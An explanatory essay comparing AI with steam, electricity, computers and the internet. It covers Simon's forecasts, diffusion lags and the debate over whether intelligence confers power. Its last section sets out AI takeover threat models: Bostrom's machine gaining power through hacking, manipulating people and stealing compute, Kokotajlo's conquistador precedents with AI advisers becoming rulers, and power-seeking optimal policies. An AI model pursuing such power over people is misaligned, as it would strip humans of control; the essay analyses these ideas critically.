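# Is Intelligence Power? AI Compared with Steam, Electricity, Computers and the Internet

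## What intelligence, power and general-purpose technology mean

Economists, historians and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Many people who expect AI to transform the world assume that machines more intelligent than people will eventually out-compete them for money, influence and control. Others answer that power comes from organisation, legitimacy, capital and time, none of which an intelligent machine supplies by itself. Both sides argue from history. Steam engines, electric motors and computers could do remarkable things well before they changed how most people worked, and the dispute is partly about whether AI is the same kind of technology.

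Radiology shows the gap on a small scale. CheXNet, a fast and free AI model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Yet *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Deena Mousa, 2025) points out that demand for human radiologists was at an all-time high eight years later. Fortune reported in May 2026 that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years, and that the country was short of them. Some of that demand has nothing to do with AI, since Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had expected AI to make the profession obsolete, now says he was speaking only of image analysis.

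A machine can beat specialists on a test while the economy and the government look much the same a year later. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about why it happens and how long it lasts. The debate is often confused from the start because people use "intelligence" and "power" in several senses at once.

### Intelligence and capability

A common definition in AI research, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Legg and Hutter based their definition on what psychologists' definitions had in common. Psychologists more often list the mental skills involved. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, names reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, among others. Legg and Hutter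 consider the two approaches compatible because they treat intelligence as the effect of such skills, and a machine might produce the same effect with skills that humans lack.

Success has causes other than intelligence, including money, allies, health and a good lawyer. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, and power means the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, the two words mean the same thing. "Intelligence is power" is then true by definition, and it doesn't help predict whether the makers of a better model will end up with more money or more votes. Legg and Hutter noticed a related problem in research on animals, where bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring.

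Their full wording is safer than the short version because a score taken over a wide range of environments filters out much of the advantage that comes from position. Wealth, for example, helps only where other people honour it, while learning quickly helps almost anywhere. But the actual world is a single environment, with its own property owners, laws and armies, and position can matter as much as skill there. To leave open whether intelligence is power, we have to define intelligence more narrowly, as skill at solving problems and learning across many domains, whether or not its possessor achieves its goals.

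Capability is a separate concept that applies to steam engines as well as chatbots. It means what a technology can do in tests or in its best use, whether or not anyone uses it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warn against reading too much into such tests. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. But the exam tests recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, more than the practical skills lawyers use every day.

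Newer tests come closer to real work. One of them, GDPval, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to the research group Epoch AI. An expert in the field ranks two pieces of work, such as spreadsheets or presentations, without knowing which came from the model and which from a professional. A model that wins these comparisons can plainly do valuable work. But the test doesn't require the model or the professional to win the client, answer for a mistake or persuade a colleague to change an old routine.

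A test can also overstate capability. A sepsis-prediction tool built by Epic, a health-records company, did well in the company's own validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of the tool's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so its validation results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

### Power

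Writers on power fall roughly into two camps, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the likelihood that a person could carry out their will despite resistance. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes defined power more broadly, as a person's present means of obtaining some future good, which need not involve anyone else. A farmer with a better plough has more power in Hobbes's sense but may have none in Dahl's.

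Power can be defined as the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against the resistance of others. Someone can have this ability without using it. Power also comes in different kinds, which do not always go together. Economic power is command over money, production and jobs; political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people; military power rests on force. A very capable tool need not hold any power itself. In a steam-powered mill, for example, the power to command workers belongs to the owner, not the engine.

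How far power can vary while skill stays fixed becomes clear in a piece of mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a position as how well a perfectly skilled agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current position, or state. R is a goal, expressed as a reward for every state. V\* is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and E is the mean over all the goals considered.

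Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in a dead end gets that one state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. Both agents are perfectly skilled, but the second has a third more power because of its position. Turner and colleagues built this measure of power to prove that in many environments most goals give a perfectly skilled agent reason to keep its options open. The measure also separates skill from position, which the short definition of intelligence combines.

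Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They argue that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for AI's effects, and that people have gained it mainly through tools. Whether high intelligence would let an AI system acquire power on its own is disputed, and no definition will settle the question.

### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions improve one kind of work. A better bread oven, for example, makes bakers more productive (Kishtainy, *A New Industrial Revolution?*, 2025). But steam power, electricity and computing raised productivity across the economy. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. In the usual account, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. These inventions can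 be institutions as well as machines. The three-masted sailing ship, for instance, led to the joint-stock company, which traders used to finance long voyages.

The third mark matters most for growth, as Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain with the help of a light bulb. Better lighting let people see their work and have fewer accidents, so it raised labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Once nearly every workplace had bulbs, the gain stayed but growth fell back to its old rate. If a technology of this kind adds 5% to output per hour over ten years, growth runs about half a percentage point higher for a decade and then the extra growth stops. The electric dynamo did more. It let engineers replace the belts and shafts that carried mechanical energy to machines, and then let factory owners rearrange the factory, so one round of gains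 followed another. (The light bulb was not quite so simple either, since demand for lighting led to the first central power stations.)

Some inventions improve the process of inventing itself. Baily and colleagues give the example of the compound microscope. Such a tool makes research cheaper or more productive, so it can raise the growth rate for much longer than a light bulb can. They judge that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is both a general-purpose technology and an invention of this kind. They also warn that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies. The three marks describe how far a technology reaches, but not when its effects will arrive or who will profit.

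### From invention to diffusion

Even after a method works, its effect on the economy can be delayed at several points. Invention is getting the method to work, innovation is turning it into a usable product, and diffusion is the spread of that product through society by many separate decisions to adopt it. Narayanan gives an AI example of each in slides for a World Bank conference. The large language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals use AI to make their own simple apps.

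Diffusion usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The standard description is an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

share(t) = 1/(1+exp(-b(t-t0)))

The left side is the fraction of eventual users who have adopted the technology by year t. Half of them have adopted it by year t0. The speed of adoption depends on b, and exp is the exponential function, e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. With b at 0.2, adoption takes about 22 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and with b at 0.5 it takes about nine. The curve is S-shaped because the yearly increase is proportional to the share who have adopted multiplied by the share who have not. That product is small both when few people have adopted and when few are left to adopt.

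The curve describes adoption but doesn't explain it. Early forecasts are also risky, because the start of the curve looks just like the start of unlimited growth. Twenty years before the midpoint, with b at 0.2, under 2% of eventual users have the technology, and their number is growing by about 22% a year. The formula also can't be used to predict how many eventual users there will be.

"Diffusion lag" can therefore mean the time from first practical use either to widespread use or to a measurable effect on the economy. The economic effect often comes later, because a technology may yield little until its users have spent money and effort on other changes, which economists call complementary investment. Steam, in Kishtainy's summary, required moving workers into factories. Electricity required rebuilding production lines, and computers required firms to reorganise their administration.

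### Adding up the savings

A technology's gain to the whole economy is roughly the percentage saving on each affected task, times the share of costs those tasks make up, times the share of firms that adopt the technology. Suppose a technology cuts the cost of certain tasks by 30%, those tasks make up 20% of all costs, and 10% of firms, typical in size and in the work they do, adopt it. Of every £100 the economy spends, £20 goes on the affected tasks, and adopting firms spend £2 of that. They save 30% of the £2, or 60 pence, so the gain to the whole economy is 0.6%.

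If every firm adopted the technology, the gain would be 6%. But if adoption follows the curve above with b at 0.2, going from 10% to 90% of firms takes 22 years and raises the gain from 0.6% to 5.4%. That adds about 0.2 percentage points to growth each year, which is small enough to be hidden by normal fluctuations in national statistics.

The rule is a version of Hulten's theorem, which Acemoglu (2025) applied to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his estimate with one from the AI company Anthropic, using the same multiplication with slightly different factors. The result is a gain in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. The two estimates use nearly the same figures for the range of tasks and for labour's share of income, and they differ because of the saving per task.

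That figure is easy to overestimate when it comes from a successful trial. Baily and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made call-centre staff 14% more productive and helped programmers finish a task almost 56% faster. They also cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company earnings. For the rule, the share of working hours that AI assists is a better guide than the share of people who use it. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss.

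The rule measures the gain from doing existing tasks more cheaply, but it omits what firms spend on reorganising and any gain from faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of Acemoglu's paper, objects mainly to the second omission. It argues that if AI improves the process of inventing, even a fairly mild change in how research is done could double productivity growth. The multiplication is a fair guide for a technology that makes existing tasks cheaper, such as the light bulb, but it is likely to give too low a figure for one that speeds up research, such as the microscope.

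Steam, electricity, computers, the internet and AI can be compared on four points: what the technology could do, how long it took to be adopted and to have effects, what had to change first, and who gained. Productivity figures help with the first three but are a poor guide to the fourth, because a 0.6% gain is the same size whether it reaches customers as lower prices, workers as wages or a single owner as profit.

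## Herbert Simon on the steam engine and the computer

Herbert Simon was a founder of AI who also spent much of his career studying how organisations make decisions. He received his doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1943 and, according to a National Academies Press biography, was chairing a department of political and social science by the age of 33. In 1975 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with his collaborator Allen Newell. The citation, which opens Newell and Simon (1976), credits them with helping to establish AI as a field. Simon won the Nobel Prize in economics three years later.

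Simon expected computers to match human thinking soon, but he also came to believe that new technologies change society slowly. He never explicitly asked whether intelligence brings power, so any answer drawn from his work is an inference.

### The 1987 essay

In 1986 Simon gave the keynote address at EDUCOM, a conference on computers in higher education. EDUCOM Bulletin published it in 1987 as *The Steam Engine and the Computer*, and the magazine Computers and People reprinted it later that year. People often said that computers had started a second industrial revolution, and Simon looked to the first one for lessons.

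Simon reckoned that the steam revolution took 150 years. Thomas Newcomen's engine, which appeared in about 1711, was used to pump water out of flooded coal mines. James Watt made important improvements in 1769 while trying to repair one of Newcomen's engines. Two generations had passed by then, and Simon thought one could still hardly speak of a revolution.

Large changes came only after other inventions. Engineers adapted the engine to boats, locomotives and power looms, which took until well into the nineteenth century. The dynamo, which at first had nothing to do with steam, then allowed steam engines to generate electricity. Simon counted the car, the light bulb, the aeroplane and the telephone among the later inventions that followed from the steam engine. He argued that many of these were as important as the steam engine itself, and that Newcomen and Watt could not have foreseen them.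 The social effects were just as hard to predict. Nobody in 1911, around the time air conditioning was invented, could have known that it would lead a large share of Americans to move to the Sunbelt.

The figure of 150 years is a judgement, since Simon gave no test for when a society counts as transformed. Some of his own examples took longer. He pointed out that many rural areas of the United States had no electricity until about 1937, more than 220 years after Newcomen's engine. He also had no rule for what counts as a descendant of steam, so a historian can make the lag much longer by including the telephone and air conditioning. Estimates of steam's contribution to economic growth are a stricter test.

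Simon's point about unforeseen inventions doesn't depend on the exact dates. It suggests, though he did not put it this way, that even a brilliant engineer in 1711 could not have used steam to dominate the economy, because most of the necessary inventions did not exist. But people made every invention in Simon's chain, so his history can't show how long the chain would take if machines did much of the inventing.

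Simon thought steam mattered so much because it had no single purpose. It supplied energy, which goes into everything people produce. "Revolutionary significance lies in generality," he wrote, eight years before Bresnahan and Trajtenberg published their account of general-purpose technologies.

### Learning by having a computer around

Simon observed that most Americans learned to drive because there was a Model T or a tractor on the farm and something needed moving, not because they took a class. He called this "education by immersion", and he had seen it happen with computers. When his university acquired its first one, an IBM 650, in about 1958, nobody knew what to do with it. The electrical engineers were afraid they would have to maintain it, and the mathematicians thought it was beneath them. It ended up in an unlocked room in the basement of the business school. Many students began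 using it, and the professors then learned to use it to avoid embarrassment.

Simon used to give executives the opposite advice. He told them to decide what they would do with a computer before buying one, and to plan the installation around those uses. By 1987 he considered this "terrible advice" and thought he should probably return his fees. Fortunately, many firms had ignored him. They bought a computer mainly to seem up to date, and found out what it was good for afterwards.

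These are stories about firms and students Simon happened to know, and he did not compare them with firms that had planned carefully. John Shore, a computer scientist at the Naval Research Laboratory, described a different experience in the same issue of Computers and People. In about 1975 he introduced word processors into his office with little training. His secretary went in tears to an administrator and took almost a year to accept the machine. Shore decided he should have insisted on a training programme. He also warned that schools that bought computers without a plan would get anxious teachers and poor results. One difference is that the students in the basement were volunteers, while the secretary had no choice. Immersion may work well for curious people with time to experiment and badly for people who fear for their jobs.

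It also has limits when the organisation itself has to change. Carnegie Mellon had a campus email system by 1987, and Simon found that students could reach him more easily, but he called this kind of change "hardly revolutionary". Microphones and films had spread professors' words further, but universities still taught by what he called the infection theory, in which a professor sprays words at a roomful of people and hopes that some stick.

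Simon argued that computers would not transform education until researchers understood learning much better and universities changed how they were organised. Teachers would need a different role, and universities would have to stop writing all their own software, just as they did not each publish their own textbooks. For every million dollars spent on hardware and systems software, he wanted a complementary investment of another million in research on learning and new teaching environments. He wrote this in the same year that the economist Robert Solow remarked on how little computers had done for the productivity statistics.

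Students could teach themselves to use the IBM 650 but could not redefine a professor's job. This suggests that some uses of a technology need only skill and access, while others need the consent of people who already have authority and may lose by agreeing. Simon drew a more hopeful conclusion. He wrote that technology is knowledge and resides in the people who invent, develop and use machines. He also thought computers were unusually good at teaching people how to use them, which is a reason to expect them to spread faster than steam engines did.

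### The forecasts

Thirty years earlier Simon had been in much more of a hurry. On 14 November 1957 he addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, in a talk that Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length:

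- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Simon was extrapolating from a handful of programs. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written one that proved theorems. Another played checkers fairly well, and a third designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

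IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the talk. In a 1994 interview, as Langlois (2002) reports in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Simon said that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. That is generous, because he had predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1967, and none had. His opponents misjudged the technology too. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) points out that many of the philosophical arguments against AI from the 1960s and 1970s failed as computers improved.

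Simon's other famous forecast is that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that people can do. RealClearHistory, like most sources, dates it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in an Open Philanthropy Project study of old AI forecasts, found it in a text from 1960. Simon was distinguishing what machines could do technically from what they could do economically. He expected people to keep an economic advantage in work that needed flexibility, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unusual problem and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting machines with fully human-level intelligence.

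The context softens Simon's economic forecast much more than his technical one. In an essay from the same year, he wrote that machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, but this prediction was wrong. In the 1987 essay, he admitted that he knew of no program that could hold a conversation on whatever subject a person raised.

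Simon was wrong about capability, at least about when it would arrive. His chess forecast did not depend on diffusion, since a program can become champion without anyone else using it. Machines that could do any human job did not exist in 1985, so firms could not have adopted them. His failed forecasts are therefore weak evidence that useful machines take decades to spread, though they do show that an expert can badly underestimate how hard the remaining problems are. Whether he was also wrong about diffusion depends on what he expected firms to do with the machines.

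### Management by machines

In his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, Simon tried to describe the working world of 1985. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything.

Simon gave an example with invented numbers. Suppose computers are 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. If the two jobs pay about the same and computer time is limited, a firm should use its computers for the accounts, where each hour of computer time replaces ten times as much labor. It will then employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are faster at both jobs.

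He added that people can cope with an unpredictable environment by building a flexible machine or by making the environment simpler. Langlois illustrates this with the American West. Explorers crossed rough country on foot, which is slow but works almost anywhere. A locomotive is far faster, but it needs tracks. Much complementary investment is like laying tracks, since a firm changes its routines and layout to suit a fairly inflexible machine. This is often cheaper than building a more flexible machine, but it takes time.

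Simon expected automation to move people out of routine production and into maintenance, design, management and personal service. In 2002, Langlois judged that these predictions had held up remarkably well and that Simon had foreseen the service economy. Some services were easier to automate than others. Cash machines reduced the number of bank tellers, but the automats of the 1950s, which sold food without waiters, failed to replace ordinary restaurants.

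Simon predicted the direction of change better than its speed. Even in this essay he expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving abilities within about ten years, although he rightly thought that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace. The essay also gives little sense of the delays he described in 1987. We can use comparative advantage to predict which jobs machines should take once firms have adjusted, but not how many years the adjustment will take. His later regret over his advice to companies suggests that he had also misunderstood how they adopt computers. His error about capability was larger than his error about diffusion, and it is much easier to document.

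Langlois added his own prediction that it would continue to make economic sense to build machines that do a narrow set of things well. General-purpose language models are evidence against this, since a single model can now attempt work from dozens of occupations. Comparative advantage also applies to general machines, as long as there isn't enough computing power for them to do everything.

The principle determines who does which tasks, but not who gets authority or income. In another of Simon's examples, computers choose a company's investments while executives deal with employees' complaints, because the computers' lead over the executives is greater in investment. The computers would make the more important decisions without owning any of the company. Presumably the owners would keep their legal power, but executives who could no longer check the computers' choices would lose some of their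 power in practice.

### Bounded rationality

Simon's best-known idea in economics is bounded rationality. People and firms have limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate, so they can't reliably find the best option. Economics textbooks assume they can. For example, suppose a firm earns 100q − q² pounds from selling q units and spends 20q pounds producing them. Its profit is 80q − q². The rate at which profit changes with output is 80 − 2q, which is zero when q is 40, so the firm should make 40 units.

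In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) objects that a real firm can only guess how much it would sell at each price. It must also choose which products to make, invent some of them, schedule the factory and worry about competitors. The hard part is finding a way to work out very roughly what a good decision would be. Firms therefore "satisfice", or look for an option that is good enough. They set a target for each thing they care about and accept an option that meets all the targets. If they find none, they search for more options and gradually lower their targets.

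Better computers help with this, but Simon thought finding the true optimum was impossible even with them. The mathematical methods of operations research can find the best answer to a simplified version of a problem, while AI methods can search a more realistic version but usually find only a satisfactory answer. Either can be very useful to a firm whose competitors are guessing. Bounded rationality therefore gives some support to the idea that intelligence is power, because someone who can search further will often find a better plan.

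The support is weaker when rivals are equally clever. If two firms each try to predict the other's reaction, and then the reaction to that reaction, the calculation never ends. Simon concluded from game theory, the mathematical study of such contests, that rational action can't be defined when competitors have unlimited power to outguess each other. In some games, players who seek only a satisfactory result can keep cooperating, while players who seek the best possible result betray each other and end up worse off.

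Much of what an economy achieves does not depend on anyone being very clever. Simon described experiments with simulated markets in which sellers knew only the lowest price they should accept and buyers knew only the highest they should pay. Prices moved towards the level that balances supply and demand almost as quickly as with fully rational traders. Companies also divide up decisions so no one person has to understand everything. Simon estimated that about 80% of economic activity in the United States takes place inside organisations rather than in markets between them, and he described both organisations and markets as vast distributed computers.

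We can infer from this that an organisation's power depends partly on how it connects many limited minds. Adding one brilliant mind, human or artificial, may improve a single step and leave the rest as slow as before. Many machines that share information easily might do much more, because they could also replace some of the connections between minds. Simon doubted that even the largest computers could plan a whole economy from the centre. But he did not say how much computing power would be enough, so we can't tell from his argument what much larger machines could do.

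### Scarce attention

In a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon applied the idea of limited minds to information. Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) reproduces his opening example. Simon's neighbours bought their daughter two rabbits, which turned out to be male and female, and the neighbourhood was soon rich in rabbits and poor in lettuce. Simon argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" because information uses up its recipients' attention, just as rabbits use up lettuce.

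Most of the time spent on information is therefore its readers' time. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report and 200 colleagues spend 15 minutes each reading it. The report takes 60 hours in total, 50 of them spent reading. If AI cuts the writing time to one hour, the total falls only to 51 hours. If the analyst then sends out three reports instead of one, the total rises to 153 hours, and the organisation may be worse off than before.

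Simon's example was a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers. Simon complained that apparently nobody had asked whether the foreign minister and his staff could read the extra messages (quoted in Caulfield, 2018, *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*). He argued that a new system relieves an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. By that standard, an AI system that reads a thousand pages and reports the two that matter is more useful to a minister than one that writes a thousand pages.

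Two other scholars replied to Simon at the time. One, the political scientist Karl Deutsch, argued that attention is useful only as part of a longer process in which people also interpret what they notice, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. That process needs memory, and Deutsch thought Simon was too willing to throw old knowledge away. Filtering may also discard the one message that turns out to matter.

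If attention is scarce, whoever decides what a minister or a voter sees has some power over them, even without being more intelligent. This is an inference from Simon's argument, which was mainly about designing better organisations. The economist Martin Shubik was more worried about politics. He pointed out that one can easily swindle small shareholders by giving them financial details they don't understand. He also wondered what to expect from the first great demagogue who could combine television with computer networks and see an audience's reactions almost instantly.

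## The dispute over whether intelligence confers power

Simon studied how minds of limited ability work together. Since the early 2000s, other writers have asked what would happen if a machine had far more ability than any person, and some have concluded that it could gain most of the power. These writers and their critics agree that intelligence is useful to someone who already has money and followers. They disagree about whether someone who starts with neither could get them through skill at solving problems alone, or would need other people to provide them, who may refuse.

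### The comparison with animals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* that intelligence can create technology from nothing, because it once did. He writes that five million years ago, other animals had claws, armour or venom, while our ancestors had fingers too weak to break a tree and no steel to pick up. Anyone watching would have thought it absurd that such creatures could melt metal, let alone alter DNA or walk on the Moon. Their descendants did all of these things, and Yudkowsky credits the brain.

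Yudkowsky uses the story against people who list the things an AI would lack. If they ask where it would get money, he answers that the first humans didn't find any either, and that people invented it, as they later invented guns. Charisma, he adds, also comes from the brain. He thinks people underrate intelligence because the word makes them picture a socially inept chess grandmaster, when they should picture whatever separates humans from mice. On this view, social skill is part of intelligence, and intelligence created most other sources of power. Yudkowsky has since taken his warnings about AI to much larger audiences, including in an October 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein.

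The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument more structure in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Bostrom thinks our survival could come to depend in the same way on a machine much more intelligent than we are. He lists six tasks at which such a machine might excel: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. A machine that started with one of these skills might use it to acquire the rest. A good hacker can steal computing power, for example, and a good inventor can earn the money to buy it. If the machine got far enough ahead of everyone else to take control of the world, it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

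The comparison between humans and other animals is good evidence that a species needs intelligence to dominate the planet, but much weaker evidence about how quickly intelligence leads to dominance. People with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering for most of our species' existence. Farming, metals and writing all came late, when people had accumulated more knowledge and lived in larger groups. The comparison also provides little evidence about individuals, since no single human ever gained power over gorillas by out-thinking them. Humans also build AI systems, own the machines they run on and decide which to switch off, whereas gorillas never had such control over humans.

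Yudkowsky wrote in his essay that promising a trip to Mars, a theory uniting physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and cures for obesity, cancer and ageing all at once would sound wrong, but only because people lack imagination. In November 2026 AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. This was an extraordinary achievement, but of everything on the list it required the least from other people, because a proof doesn't need the patients, factories and regulators that a cure for cancer does.

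### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Humans took so long to dominate animals that their example can't settle whether a newcomer could gain power quickly. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, looked for faster cases in human history. He was replying to a common assumption that an AI would need godlike technology to take over the world.

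In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled the city through him. He then marched to the coast, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. The people of Tenochtitlán drove him out in 1520, but he returned with native allies and captured the city the next year.

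Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting, ambushed him there and governed through a series of puppet rulers, although the Spanish did not secure the whole region until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque, with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers in a typical battle, set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success by saying he completed this plan by 1513, since his attack on Aden failed that year. He still took several of the region's most valuable ports from richer and more populous states, some of which had more cannon than he did.

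Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain all this. Suppose Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. They would have known the country far better than he did, yet Kokotajlo thinks they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, including knowing whom to befriend, when they could break a promise and how to talk their way out of a losing position. An AI might therefore need only a modest lead in such skills to gain power. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, rather than robots fighting a war against people. The advisers would then turn out to be the real rulers.

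The usual objection to the conquistador example is disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a history textbook, credits smallpox as much as Spanish arms and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlán. Kokotajlo replied to similar comments on his essay that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had held the emperor captive and fled the city. It also killed Cortés's allies, and the defenders who survived still fought hard. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. His reply is stronger for Mexico than for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Afonso had no help from disease, but he had the most support from home and was trying to hold ports, which is much easier than governing an empire.

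Local allies matter even more. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards joined 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors in the final assault on Tenochtitlán. One could describe the same events as a revolt by the Aztecs' resentful neighbours, after which a small foreign contingent ended up in power. Kokotajlo attributes the alliance to Spanish diplomacy, which is partly right, but Cortés did not create the resentment and might have failed where people were content with their rulers.

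Kokotajlo rejects luck as the main explanation because three such conquerors came from one corner of Europe within a few decades, and he knows of few comparable failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that came to arrest Cortés, was among those who failed. In 1528 he led about 300 men into Florida, where there was no empire with a capital to occupy and an emperor to capture, and only four of them ever reached Mexico.

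Cortés and Pizarro each captured a ruler whom millions of people already obeyed. They did not persuade those millions one by one or build a government of their own, at least at first. Their conquests are evidence that power rests on authority, and that an outsider can seize authority quickly where one person holds most of it.

The conquests are weaker evidence about intelligence. Kokotajlo attributes the Spaniards' cunning to experience and does not claim that they were cleverer than the Aztecs. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast. Kokotajlo adds that "perhaps" greater intelligence would give an AI the same benefits as experience. His argument depends heavily on that step, but some of what the conquerors knew, such as how a frightened court behaves, may be hard to learn except by trying. Even the most skilful conqueror did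 not always keep what he won. Afonso's rivals at home eventually had him demoted, and the Portuguese crown kept the ports.

### Authority and trust

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, believes the debate has confused intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls giving someone a definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, based on success in achieving goals. The other person replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive. Patel adds that it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people plainly aren't the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power is less closely related to this skill than to height.

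Patel thinks games have misled people about how much power intelligence confers. In Go or Diplomacy, the rules give every player a similar position, so the better strategist usually wins. Trump, by contrast, can get things done because he holds authority from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Patel accepts that a machine could have a politician's skills and ambitions. But he argues that companies are training AI systems to do valuable work such as coding, and that getting better at coding does not bring a system much closer to a president's kind of power.

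His remark about height is a guess, and even if it were right it would not prove much, because a trait can be necessary for power without distinguishing the very powerful from the fairly powerful. Nearly everyone who becomes a head of government is clever enough to run a campaign and follow a briefing. Among such people, ambition, charm and luck may decide who wins, but someone without that minimum of intelligence would have had no chance.

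Patel's more interesting argument concerns groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has found that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Patel's explanation is that intelligence spills over. Cleverer societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complicated as a space shuttle. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and became an imperial power. (The national figures need care, because rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores.)

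Patel expects automated firms to out-compete other firms in the ordinary ways, by making better products at lower cost. He does not expect one brilliant AI to outwit everyone. A great deal of power could still shift through ordinary competition. Shareholders could keep most of their control while workers, rival companies and perhaps governments lost much of their power.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position by splitting intelligence into capability and power. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, has two diagrams of how better AI might lead to a loss of human control. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, locates the main disagreement in these diagrams. People who fear superintelligence treat a more capable system as roughly the same as a more powerful one. Narayanan and Kapoor insert a step between the two, in which people decide what the system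 may do. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, develops the point. It argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

A model that became twice as good at finance overnight would still need a bank to open an account for it and a client to trust it with money. Its new skill might persuade them, but they would still decide. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that regulators should worry less about how fast capability grows and more about how people deploy it.

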